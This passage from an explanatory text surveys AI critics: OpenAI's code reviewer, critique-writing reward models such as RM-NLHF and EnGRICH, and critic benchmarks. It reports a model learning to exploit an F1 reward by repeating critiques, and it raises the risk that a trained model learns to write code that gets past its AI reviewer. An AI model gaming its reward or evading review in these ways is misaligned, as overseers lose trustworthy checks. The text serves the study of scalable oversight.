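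Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a review comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50 per cent chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. At 30 per cent, the average saving is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so leaving the comment out is better. If the problem is a typo that would take only 2 minutes to deal with later, even a comment that is certain to be right wastes 8 minutes.

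Trębacz and colleagues make a different trade-off for critics that check a model's code during training, accepting more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. Such a critic can also use extra information about the task, so it does not have to guess what the developer intended. They warn against using one critic for both jobs, because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive critic might learn to write overly cautious code.

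OpenAI published several figures from the reviewer's use:

- Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments within OpenAI.
- It commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had written entirely by itself. Those comments led to a change 46 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for comments on human-written code.
- More than 80 per cent of reactions to its comments were positive.
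- By October 2025, it was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

None of these figures measures precision. A developer may follow a wrong comment or ignore a correct one, and people who react to a comment are not a random sample of those who read it. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz recalled thinking at first that some comments were wrong and realising only after an hour's work that they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to rate the reviewer's comments on public projects also found it difficult to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Inserted bugs had reduced this problem for CriticGPT, but the bugs in a new pull request are not known in advance.

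The comparison between human-written and Codex-written code is important because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code. The model has the usual blind spots of self-critique, and it might also learn in training to write code that gets past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues regard the 46 and 53 per cent as similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. Another result is less reassuring, because when they limited how long the reviewer could reason, its ability to find known problems declined faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

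They also worry that developers will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using the reviewer in addition to human review, not as a replacement. Human review may be hard to maintain as agents produce more code. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025, and warned that review could become the bottleneck.

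### Evidence from outside OpenAI

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three automatic reviewers on public Python projects. Developers marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's 2,267 comments.

Copilot's higher rate does not necessarily mean it was right more often. Missing or faulty functions were the subject of 18.1 per cent of its resolved comments, compared with 88.6 per cent of Codex's. Documentation, which is usually easier to fix, was the subject of 19.8 per cent of Copilot's. "Resolved" also means only that someone closed the discussion, so the rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's count of code changes.

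Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments to learn why developers had not acted on them. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose, which happened in 112 cases. In another 67, the comment was wrong. A critic with access to the whole project can avoid some of these mistakes, but it still has no access to intentions that nobody wrote down.

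Results also vary widely between products. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, and developers' responses to them. Developers accepted 36.4 per cent of the comments and rejected 56.3 per cent, and the rest led to discussion.

These studies start from the comments a reviewer made, so they cannot measure the problems it missed. To address this, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (*Code Review Agent Benchmark*, 2026) collected comments that people had made on 184 pull requests and turned each into an automatic test that fails until someone fixes the problem. Each reviewer then commented on the original code, and a programming agent revised the code using those comments.

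| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | All 234 tests passed | 42 tests that run the code passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Codex made the fewest comments and came last overall, as expected of a reviewer that prioritizes precision. But it tied for first place on the tests that run the code, with a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. The other tests inspect the program's text and can require the particular solution the human reviewer had in mind. In one case, Claude Code pointed out that a database field was too short and suggested a longer limit, but the revised code failed because the test required a field type with no limit.

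This benchmark's tests come from human reviewers' comments, so human reviewers would score 100 per cent. The model reviewers' low scores therefore partly reflect a difference in what people and models comment on. The four model reviewers together passed 41.5 per cent of the tests, but Zhang, Ruan and colleagues judged 84 per cent of a sample of 92 model comments useful.

Testing on bugs that people discovered only later removes this advantage for human reviewers. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 such bugs to the pull requests that introduced them. Developers had merged all these changes, so any human review beforehand had failed to stop the bug. The best of the automatic reviewers, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. With GPT-5.2, the rate was 45.8 per cent for high-severity bugs and 27.0 per cent for medium-severity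 ones.

The group's earlier paper, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that reviewers designed to find every hidden problem also reported many spurious ones, as CriticGPT does with a high length modifier. In the newer study, having a model criticise and revise its own review improved both the detection rate and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. More computation can therefore improve both, but a developer still has to choose a balance between them.

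A code reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Model judges considered 78.0 per cent of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, useful, but it found only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs. A developer who saw only those comments would have little reason to suspect how much it had missed. OpenAI's figures on code changes and positive reactions don't measure missed bugs either. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, which is closer to such a measure, but they give no numbers.

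## Reward models that write critiques, and human critiques as a check on them

A reward model that writes critiques can do well on benchmarks while giving false reasons for its verdicts, because the training algorithm uses only the verdict and usually nobody reads the critique. In 2026, several research groups tried to correct this by comparing the model's critiques with human ones during training.

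### From reading critiques to writing them

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) added critiques to the input of a standard reward model. Another language model wrote a short critique of each answer, which the researchers attached to the answer. They then trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. The table shows how often the reward model scored the better answer higher on the code and reasoning questions of RewardBench, a test for reward models.

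| Who wrote the critiques | Built on Llama 2 (7B) | Built on Command (35B) | Built on Command R (35B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the reward models built on Llama 2 and Command, which had not yet been trained on preferences. Critiques from the small Llama 2 Chat lowered the weakest reward model's accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Command R had already been trained on many preferences, and all six sets of critiques that Ye and colleagues tried made the reward model built on it less accurate on these questions.

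Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique can be worth 40 preference pairs, because 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo gave better results than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 pairs without critiques, or about 18 pairs per critique. The method also takes extra compute after training, because the model that writes the critiques has to criticise every answer before the reward model scores it.

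*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Critic-RM, a method from Meta that uses one model to write critiques and predict rewards. The model writes several critiques of each answer in a human-labelled pair and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each. Critic-RM keeps the pair only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average score. The model then summarises its critiques or selects the ones it rates highest. It learns to write these critiques and then to predict a reward from the answer and critique together. Its accuracy was 3.7 to 7.3 per cent higher than that of standard reward models and LLM judges.

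Critic-RM uses human labels to check only the scores of its critiques, so a critique with a false claim can stay in the training data if its score agrees with the human label and the model rates the critique highly. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques that such reward models write as mainly a by-product of the reward.

DeepSeek-GRM, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its own criteria to suit each question and then critiques the answers, whereas Prometheus takes its rubric from the user. DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning and designed it to become more accurate when given more computation for each judgement.

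### Why a two-way choice rewards guessing

Developers usually train generative reward models with an outcome reward. The model earns 1 if its choice between two answers matches the preference label and 0 if it doesn't, so the critique affects the reward only by influencing the choice.

An outcome reward works fairly well in mathematics because faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. A choice between two answers is much easier to get right by luck. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, and the model guesses in the other 40 per cent. Half of the guesses are right, so the model's accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. A quarter of its right verdicts (20 out of 80) come with unsound critiques.

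More generally, if s is the share of sound critiques and k is the number of options, then

share of right verdicts with unsound critiques = [(1 − s)/k] / [s + (1 − s)/k]

When s is 0.6 and there are 1,000 possible answers, this share is below 0.1 per cent. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer, but they can't do this with a preference between two answers.

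Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba, measured how often models reach the right verdict but give a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time. The rate was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model from the *RM-R1* family, which writes its own rubric or solves the problem before it judges. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

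In one example, a reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war. Answer B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The reward model chose A, as people did. But it wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better structured, while the human critique faulted B for inaccuracy. An outcome reward depends only on which answer the model chooses, so this critique receives the same reward as one that identifies the error.

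### Detecting a flawed critique

The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, an open dataset from 2025. Its annotators compared two answers to the same request and explained their preferences in writing. The requests cover general conversation, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. The preference labels reflect the majority of several annotators, who may prefer the same answer for different reasons.

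Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to tell sound critiques from flawed ones. They took 49 critiques written by reward models and marked each as correct or incorrect by hand. They then had three models do the same. In one version, the model was given only the question, the answers and the critique. In the others, it measured how closely the critique agreed with the human one, using either every argument or only the core arguments, those strong enough to decide the comparison on their own.

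| Assessing model | No human critique | All arguments, recall | Core arguments, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 right | 46 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

All three models did better with access to the human critique. Without it, GPT-4o mini scored 13 out of 49, far worse than random guessing. If 36 of the 49 critiques were flawed, a model that approved every critique would also score 13, and one that rejected every critique would score 36, the same as Gemini without the human critique. Raw accuracy may therefore overstate how well some of these models judge critiques.

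Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with core arguments because it was much cheaper than Gemini and because rewarding recall alone had encouraged long lists of criticisms. GPT-5 mini was right about 42 of the 49 critiques, or 86 per cent. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be roughly 73 to 93 per cent.

"Flawed" in the 26, 34 and 44 per cent figures therefore means only that Gemini judged that the critique's arguments did not match those in the human critique closely enough. Gemini was also grading its own critiques for the 26 per cent figure.

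### RM-NLHF

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a training method called RM-NLHF, short for reward modelling from natural language human feedback. It adds a process reward, which depends on the critique behind the verdict:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique's F1 with the human critique is 0.5 or less
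- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 is above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model judges the same pair four times. Two judgements have the right verdict and a sound critique, one has the right verdict and a flawed critique, and one has the wrong verdict. The table shows each judgement's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO.

| Judgement | Outcome reward | Advantage | RM-NLHF reward with λ = 0.5 | Advantage |
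|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound critique | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, sound critique | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, flawed critique | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1 |

Training on the outcome reward strengthens the lucky guess as much as the sound judgements. RM-NLHF neither strengthens nor weakens the lucky guess in this group, but it would still strengthen one in a group where most verdicts were wrong.

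A critique gets no reward when the verdict is wrong, even if it resembles the human critique. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, benchmark accuracy fell and the quality of the critiques stopped improving late in training. In long runs, the model also learned to exploit the F1 measure by repeating the same critique, which raised its process reward while its verdicts got worse. They fixed this by telling GPT-5 mini to give 0 to any critique that repeats itself.

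#### A substitute for human critiques

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. MetaRM takes the question, both answers and the model's critique as input, and it is trained on the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the real reward is known.

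The reward model's critiques change during training, so a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update it at every step with fresh critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs before using it on the other data. In a smaller experiment, they hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. Using the updated MetaRM on that half worked about as well as using human critiques for the whole dataset. Using the process reward on one half and only the outcome reward on the other did worse than using only the outcome reward throughout. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals.

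#### Results

The 7-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF averaged 63.4 per cent on seven tests of agreement with preference labels, compared with 61.6 for the same training without the process reward. The 63.4 is calculated from the seven published scores. The published average of 64.8 does not match those scores, so the gain is about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0, which was higher than RM-R1 models of the same size (70.4), though they were trained on different data. It was close to GPT-5 (74.6), which had no special training as a judge.

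The process reward also changed what the critiques contained. Critiques from the version trained only on outcomes relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". RM-NLHF's critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. They also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 in the outcome-only version's critiques.

A test in which another model acted on the critiques is more informative than a comparison of their vocabulary, because a critique can use varied words and still be wrong. Both versions criticised the same pairs of answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, instructed to change only what the critique mentioned. On 164 programming exercises, 87.2 per cent of the new programs passed with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3 per cent with the other version's. That is a difference of only eight programs, and the gains on mathematics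 and open-ended requests were smaller.

The researchers also trained a chat model with each version as the reward model. Averaged over four LLM judges, the chat model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 39.4 per cent. Its answers were shorter, so the judges were not just rewarding length.

### EnGRICH

Other methods from 2026 use written reasons in similar ways. R-Align has a model judge whether a critique's reasoning agrees with a reference explanation. RC-GRPO breaks the human critique into separate reasons and matches them one by one with the model's reasons. It then multiplies the match score by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so a correct guess that shares no reasons with the human critique scores zero.

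Li, Wang and colleagues object in *EnGRICH* (October 2026) that all these methods reduce a human critique to one number. A score of 0.4 does not show which point a critique missed. Their method turns human critiques into rubrics. The training set has 12,000 pairs with human critiques, all from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 with only preference labels.

Training uses two helper models:

1. **The rubric generator** reads the question and both answers and lists one to five key points that a good critique should make. It first learns from rubrics that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max derived from the human critiques.
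2. **The verifier** compares the reward model's critique with the rubric. It labels each key point as a match, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point.

If m, u and e are the numbers of matching, missing and incorrect points, then

precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the reward model writes this critique of the two Apollo 11 answers: "The second answer names the right astronauts. The first wrongly includes Collins. Neither says how long they stayed outside."

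| Key point in the rubric | Label |
|---|---|
| The first answer wrongly says that Collins walked on the Moon | Match |
| The first answer leaves out the time spent outside | Match |
| The second answer names the right astronauts | Match |
| The second answer gives the wrong landing date | Missing |
| The second answer gives the time spent outside | Incorrect |

Here m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, so Keypoint-F1 is 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the critique had said nothing about the time in the second answer, that point would also count as missing and the score would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. A contradiction therefore lowers the score more than an omission does.

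The reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with Keypoint-F1 in place of the yes-or-no process reward and λ set to 0.5. The reward for the Apollo critique would be 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.33 if its verdict were right.

The labels also help when all eight of the model's judgements of a pair are wrong, a problem that Critique-GRPO addressed in mathematics. EnGRICH picks one failed judgement and shows the model that judgement's critique, the rubric and the label for each point, but not the right verdict. If the revised judgement chooses the right answer, it replaces the failed one in the group.

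This step brings back some of the original problem, because a revision is accepted on its verdict alone, and a model that guesses again will be right half the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision does not prove that the critique improved, and that another attempt without the rubric might work as well.

The rubric generator keeps learning throughout, and its reward is higher when its rubric ranks the reward model's critiques in the correct order. For pairs with human critiques, that order puts critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones, and the rubric derived from the human critique ranks critiques whose verdicts are equally good. For the other 48,000 pairs, the order depends only on the verdicts.

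#### Main results and ablations

Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, with each method and averaged their accuracy on seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Outcome reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat the outcome reward by about 3 points on both models. RM-NLHF scored about the same as the outcome reward, although Wang and colleagues had found a gain of 1.9 points. Their version had three times as many human critiques and started from models that reason at length, and either could explain why their gain was larger. RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only the 12,000 pairs that had one. It still came close to the outcome reward, which had five times as much data.

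Li and colleagues then removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The last column shows the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques by comparing their core arguments with those in human critiques, as in RM-NLHF.

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B | Flawed critiques, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No revision of failed judgements | 68.3% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
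| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9% | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Only the outcome reward for the 48,000 pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator fixed after its first training | 66.2% | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Removing Keypoint-F1 hurt the critiques most, as one would expect if the reward works as intended, and freezing the rubric generator hurt the verdicts most. With a frozen generator, Gemma3-12B did slightly worse than with the plain outcome reward, and Qwen3-4B did about the same. Rubrics learned from human critiques were therefore not enough to improve the verdicts. The gain depended on training the generator further, mostly on pairs with only preference labels.

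Li and colleagues repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, keeping all 60,000 preference labels each time. The model's verdicts and critiques both improved as the number rose. The verifier hardly needed the human critiques, and the researchers suggest that an untrained model could replace it.

EnGRICH's reward model was also more useful than the outcome-only reward model for training another model. A small chat model trained with it followed all the checkable instructions in 87.1 per cent of prompts, up from 84.8 per cent before training. Training with the outcome-only reward model lowered the figure to 83.7 per cent.

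### Sound critiques that differ from the human one

RM-NLHF, RC-GRPO and EnGRICH all treat agreement with human reasons as a sign that a critique is sound. But an answer can have several faults, and an annotator may mention only one. EnGRICH instructs its verifier to count "a different reason" as missing, even if that reason is true.

In the French Revolution example, the model praised answer A for listing several connected causes, while the annotator criticised answer B for attributing the revolution mainly to the king. These are nearly the same observation, but RM-NLHF's rules match two arguments only if they concern the same answer and are both praise or both criticism. If the annotator is right about B, the model was still wrong to call both answers factually correct.

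Under the scoring rules, a critique can include the human argument and still miss the process reward. If the annotator names a fatal error, RM-NLHF counts it as the only core argument. A model critique that lists this error and two other decisive faults has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, just short of earning the reward. The score is the same whether the two extra faults are real or invented.

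The published results allow a rough estimate of how often a critique labelled flawed is actually sound. On HelpSteer3, 82.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 80.4 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were right. Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. If they always did, the critiques labelled flawed led to the right verdict about 54 per cent of the time for Gemini and 58 per cent for Claude. Sound critiques should lead to the right verdict much more often than that. If unsound ones do so only half the time, about 9 per cent of Gemini's critiques labelled flawed and 16 per cent of Claude's were sound.

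This estimate suggests that most of the labels are right, but it depends heavily on the assumption that unsound critiques do no better or worse than a coin toss. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, the same calculation gives 45 per cent, so unsound critiques can do worse than chance. If Gemini's and Claude's did too, more of their critiques labelled "flawed" were sound than the estimate suggests. Unsound critiques can also beat chance, for example if a model favours detailed answers and people usually do too.

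Li and colleagues found much less agreement when they broke the critiques into single claims and matched them with the claims in the human critiques. They used only pairs for which every model had the right verdict. EnGRICH's critiques had an average F1 of 18 per cent with Qwen3-4B and 19 per cent with Gemma3-12B. Even the best of these critics made mostly different points from the annotators, although its main argument usually matched theirs.

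Such differences matter more as critics improve. A reward based on the paid reviewers' critiques would have given CriticGPT no credit for finding bugs the reviewers missed, and could have taught it not to report them. EnGRICH is less prone to this problem because its rubric generator can list points that no annotator made. But Keypoint-F1 considers only the points in the rubric, so it doesn't penalize a critic for hallucinating a flaw outside the rubric.

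DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to check the critic's reported flaws against the proof itself, instead of comparing the critique with a human one. The critic can therefore earn full reward for reporting a flaw that no person has noticed, and a hallucinated flaw counts against it. The check depends on the accuracy of the second model, which may make the same mistakes as the critic.

It is also harder to apply outside mathematics. Whether a step in a proof follows has a definite answer, but the quality of a critique of a message to a grieving friend is partly a matter of taste. In the 49-critique test, models that judged critiques without a human one did badly, but they had not been specially trained for the task, so a trained checker might do better. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* checks critiques of code another way, by testing whether they help a second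 model produce a working program.

Wang and colleagues suggest that human critiques may prove unnecessary. They also warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit regions or cultures with other preferences. A reward model trained to match those critiques would learn one group's reasons for preferring an answer and apply those reasons to people who do not share them.

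## Testing critics on answers with known flaws

When people have already found or planted the flaws in an answer, researchers can check a critique against those flaws instead of relying only on whether it sounds right. For example, a Python program that should print the three greatest of ten mountain heights might skip any height equal to the one before it. If the three highest mountains measure 900, 900 and 800 metres, it prints only 900 and 800. Researchers could test a critique of this program in three ways.

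| Test | The critique passes if | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a human critique | It makes the same point as a programmer who explained the bug | A real fault that the programmer did not mention |
| Locating a marked flaw | It picks out the line that skips equal heights | A false reason for picking that line |
| Correction | A program rewritten in response to it works | A useless critique, if the writer would have fixed the bug anyway |

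### Human reference critiques in CriticEval

Lan, Zhang and colleagues used the first test on a large scale in *CriticEval* (2024). They measured four abilities, which they call dimensions:

- **Feedback:** criticising and scoring one response
- **Comparison:** explaining which of two responses is better
- **Correction:** rewriting a response
- **Meta-feedback:** scoring another critic's feedback

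The nine types of task are translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat, handling harmful requests, mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved with a program, and code with and without the results of running it. Each has about 100 inputs, with responses that range from poor to correct.

GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, and human annotators checked and revised them, whereas Sun and colleagues had used GPT-4's references unrevised. GPT-4 then graded new critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference critique fixed at 8. Its scores for feedback had a correlation of 0.66 with human scores when it saw the references and 0.47 when it didn't, compared with an average of 0.79 for people.

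The models in the study are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 averaged 7.8, compared with 6.2 for the open model InternLM2-20B and 5.9 for GPT-3.5. UltraCM, the critic trained on UltraFeedback, scored 4.1 for feedback, the same as a Llama 2 chat model five times its size.

GPT-4's near-human score is hard to interpret because GPT-4 also drafted the reference critiques and graded the critiques being tested. *CriticEval* acknowledges that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat.

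Lan and colleagues also tested whether the human-checked critiques were useful. On mathematics and code, models produced a correct answer 43.7 per cent of the time with these critiques, 14.4 per cent with no critique and 13.0 per cent with their own critiques. But GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the critiques for these tasks, so some critiques may have revealed the solution.

High-quality responses were the hardest to criticise. Annotators classed 48 per cent of the errors in them as subtle, compared with 9 per cent in low-quality responses.

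### Errors marked by experts in FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long answers in which experts had marked the errors. The mountain program comes from their collection. The experts varied by subject:

- **Medicine:** Clinicians, most of them general practitioners in the UK, assessed GPT-4's answers to exam questions. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.
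- **Science:** Twenty specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, checked deliberately flawed solutions and often rewrote them to make the errors harder to spot.
- **Law:** Six US lawyers reviewed arguments about contracts and evidence.
- **Surgery:** A surgical resident and a general practitioner reviewed each argument.
- **Lojban:** The main reviewer for this constructed language had chaired the committee that defines it.
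- **Python:** Two programmers reviewed each program and the arguments for and against it.

A further dataset contains mathematical and scientific problems with errors that GPT-4 introduced and the researchers checked.

In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether an answer was flawed and, if so, name the flaw. A Claude model then judged whether the named flaw was the one experts had marked. For several datasets, other experts did the same tasks.

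| Material | People | Verdict, F1: best model | Verdict, F1: people | Named the marked flaw: best model | Named the marked flaw: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | One clinician | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | One programmer | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but a bad reason | One programmer | – | – | 40% | 26% |
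| Legal arguments | One legal expert | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban arguments | One Lojban expert | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgical arguments | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The best model matched or clearly beat the people on most of these tasks, but the comparison favours the models. Each model figure is the best of eight results, while the human figure usually comes from one person per item. The people also reviewed only a small part of the surgical and Lojban material, and their 85 per cent on surgery comes from 39 flawed sentences.

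The medical result is the most lopsided, but its answer key is the least certain. The questions came from a US exam, while most of the clinicians had trained in the UK. The clinicians who marked the errors chose the official answer only 51 to 59 per cent of the time, and Recchia and colleagues dropped questions on which neither clinician had chosen it. MedQA, the source of the questions, has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

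Critics find it harder to name the right flaw than to reach the right verdict. On the science questions in the 2025 version, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini all had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.70 for their verdicts. But GPT-4o named the marked error in only 41 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 65 per cent for Claude and 62 per cent for o3-mini.

This difference arose partly because GPT-4o noticed fewer flaws and partly because it was worse at explaining those it noticed. It rejected 75 per cent of the flawed solutions, while o3-mini and Claude each rejected over 90 per cent. The F1 score did not show this gap because GPT-4o also approved more of the correct solutions. Among the flawed solutions that each model rejected, GPT-4o named the marked error in about 55 per cent, o3-mini in 65 and Claude in 71.

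Even experts can disagree about which error comes first. Given the correct and flawed science solutions side by side, o3 picked the same first error as the experts in 79 per cent of cases. Some of the other 21 per cent are probably o3's mistakes, but others may arise because readers differ on whether a misleading sentence counts as an error.

### Corrections in RealCritic

A correction test does not require a reference critique. To show why this matters, *RealCritic* had people assess critiques from CriticBench, which gives a critique full credit if its verdict is right.

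| Human assessment | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Whether a critique reached the right verdict was a poor guide to how people rated it. Nearly a third of the critiques with the right verdict were poor (26.0 out of 81.3). People rated 78 per cent of the critiques with the wrong verdict as high quality, compared with 68 per cent of those with the right one, but wrong verdicts were uncommon, so the difference may be due to chance.

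The benchmark contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science problems, about half of them correct. A model criticises each solution and then gives a corrected answer. A model that left every solution unchanged would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | Solving the problem itself | After criticising its own solution | After criticising another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
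| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

All six models in the study beat the 50 per cent baseline when they criticised another model's solutions. But GPT-4o would have scored 3.5 points higher if it had ignored the solution and solved the problem itself. Three other models would also have scored higher that way, though one of them, Llama 3.1, would have gained only 0.2 points. A wrong solution can evidently mislead a critic that would otherwise have found the answer.

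Models might pass correction tests by solving each problem from scratch. This result suggests that these models did more than that, because otherwise their scores in the first and last columns would have been about the same. The researchers also adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this shortcut.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was the only model whose average score rose after it criticised its own solutions. But its first attempts at college mathematics scored 20 per cent, when every other model scored at least 40, and self-critique raised its score to 44 per cent. The low first score may reflect a problem with the format of its answers, as with the suspiciously low first score in one of the earlier self-correction studies. A similar problem may explain large losses on multiple-choice questions, such as one Qwen model's fall from 86 to 51 per cent on a science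 test when it reviewed its own answers.

### Checking each step twice

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They had noticed that existing critics often just repeated a step's reasoning and then approved it.

The training had two stages. First, Qwen2.5-72B criticised each solution one step at a time. It then wrote a second critique of each step, which either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in the first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if all the judgements in the second critiques matched human labels, and had the model merge each pair of critiques into one. They fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,500 of the results.

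In the data the researchers kept, the second look corrected the first judgement on 565 of 4,100 wrong steps and 738 of 23,706 correct ones. These figures can't show how often a second look does harm, because the researchers removed every solution in which it led to a wrong judgement.

The second stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded the critic only for finding the first wrong step or correctly reporting that there was none. One version used about 40,700 solutions labelled by people. Another used 14,200 that a program had labelled by cutting each solution off after every step and having a model finish it several times. If most attempts succeeded when the solution was cut off before a certain step, but none did when it was cut off after that step or any later one, the program marked that step as the first error.

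| Critic | Average F1 on six tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 34.1 |
| After the first stage | 54.1 |
| After both stages, automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After both stages, human labels | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 |

F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic has to find the first wrong step, with accuracy on correct ones. The 20-point gain in the first stage comes from the combination of longer critiques, selection by human labels and the second check, so the second check explains only part of it. Without any of this training, a general reasoning model of the same size (last in the table) came within 4 points of the best version.

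The critiques also helped Qwen2.5-72B correct its solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 77 to 82 per cent when it revised them using the trained critic's comments. With comments from the general reasoning model, accuracy rose to 83.4 per cent, but that model often included the correct answer in its critique.

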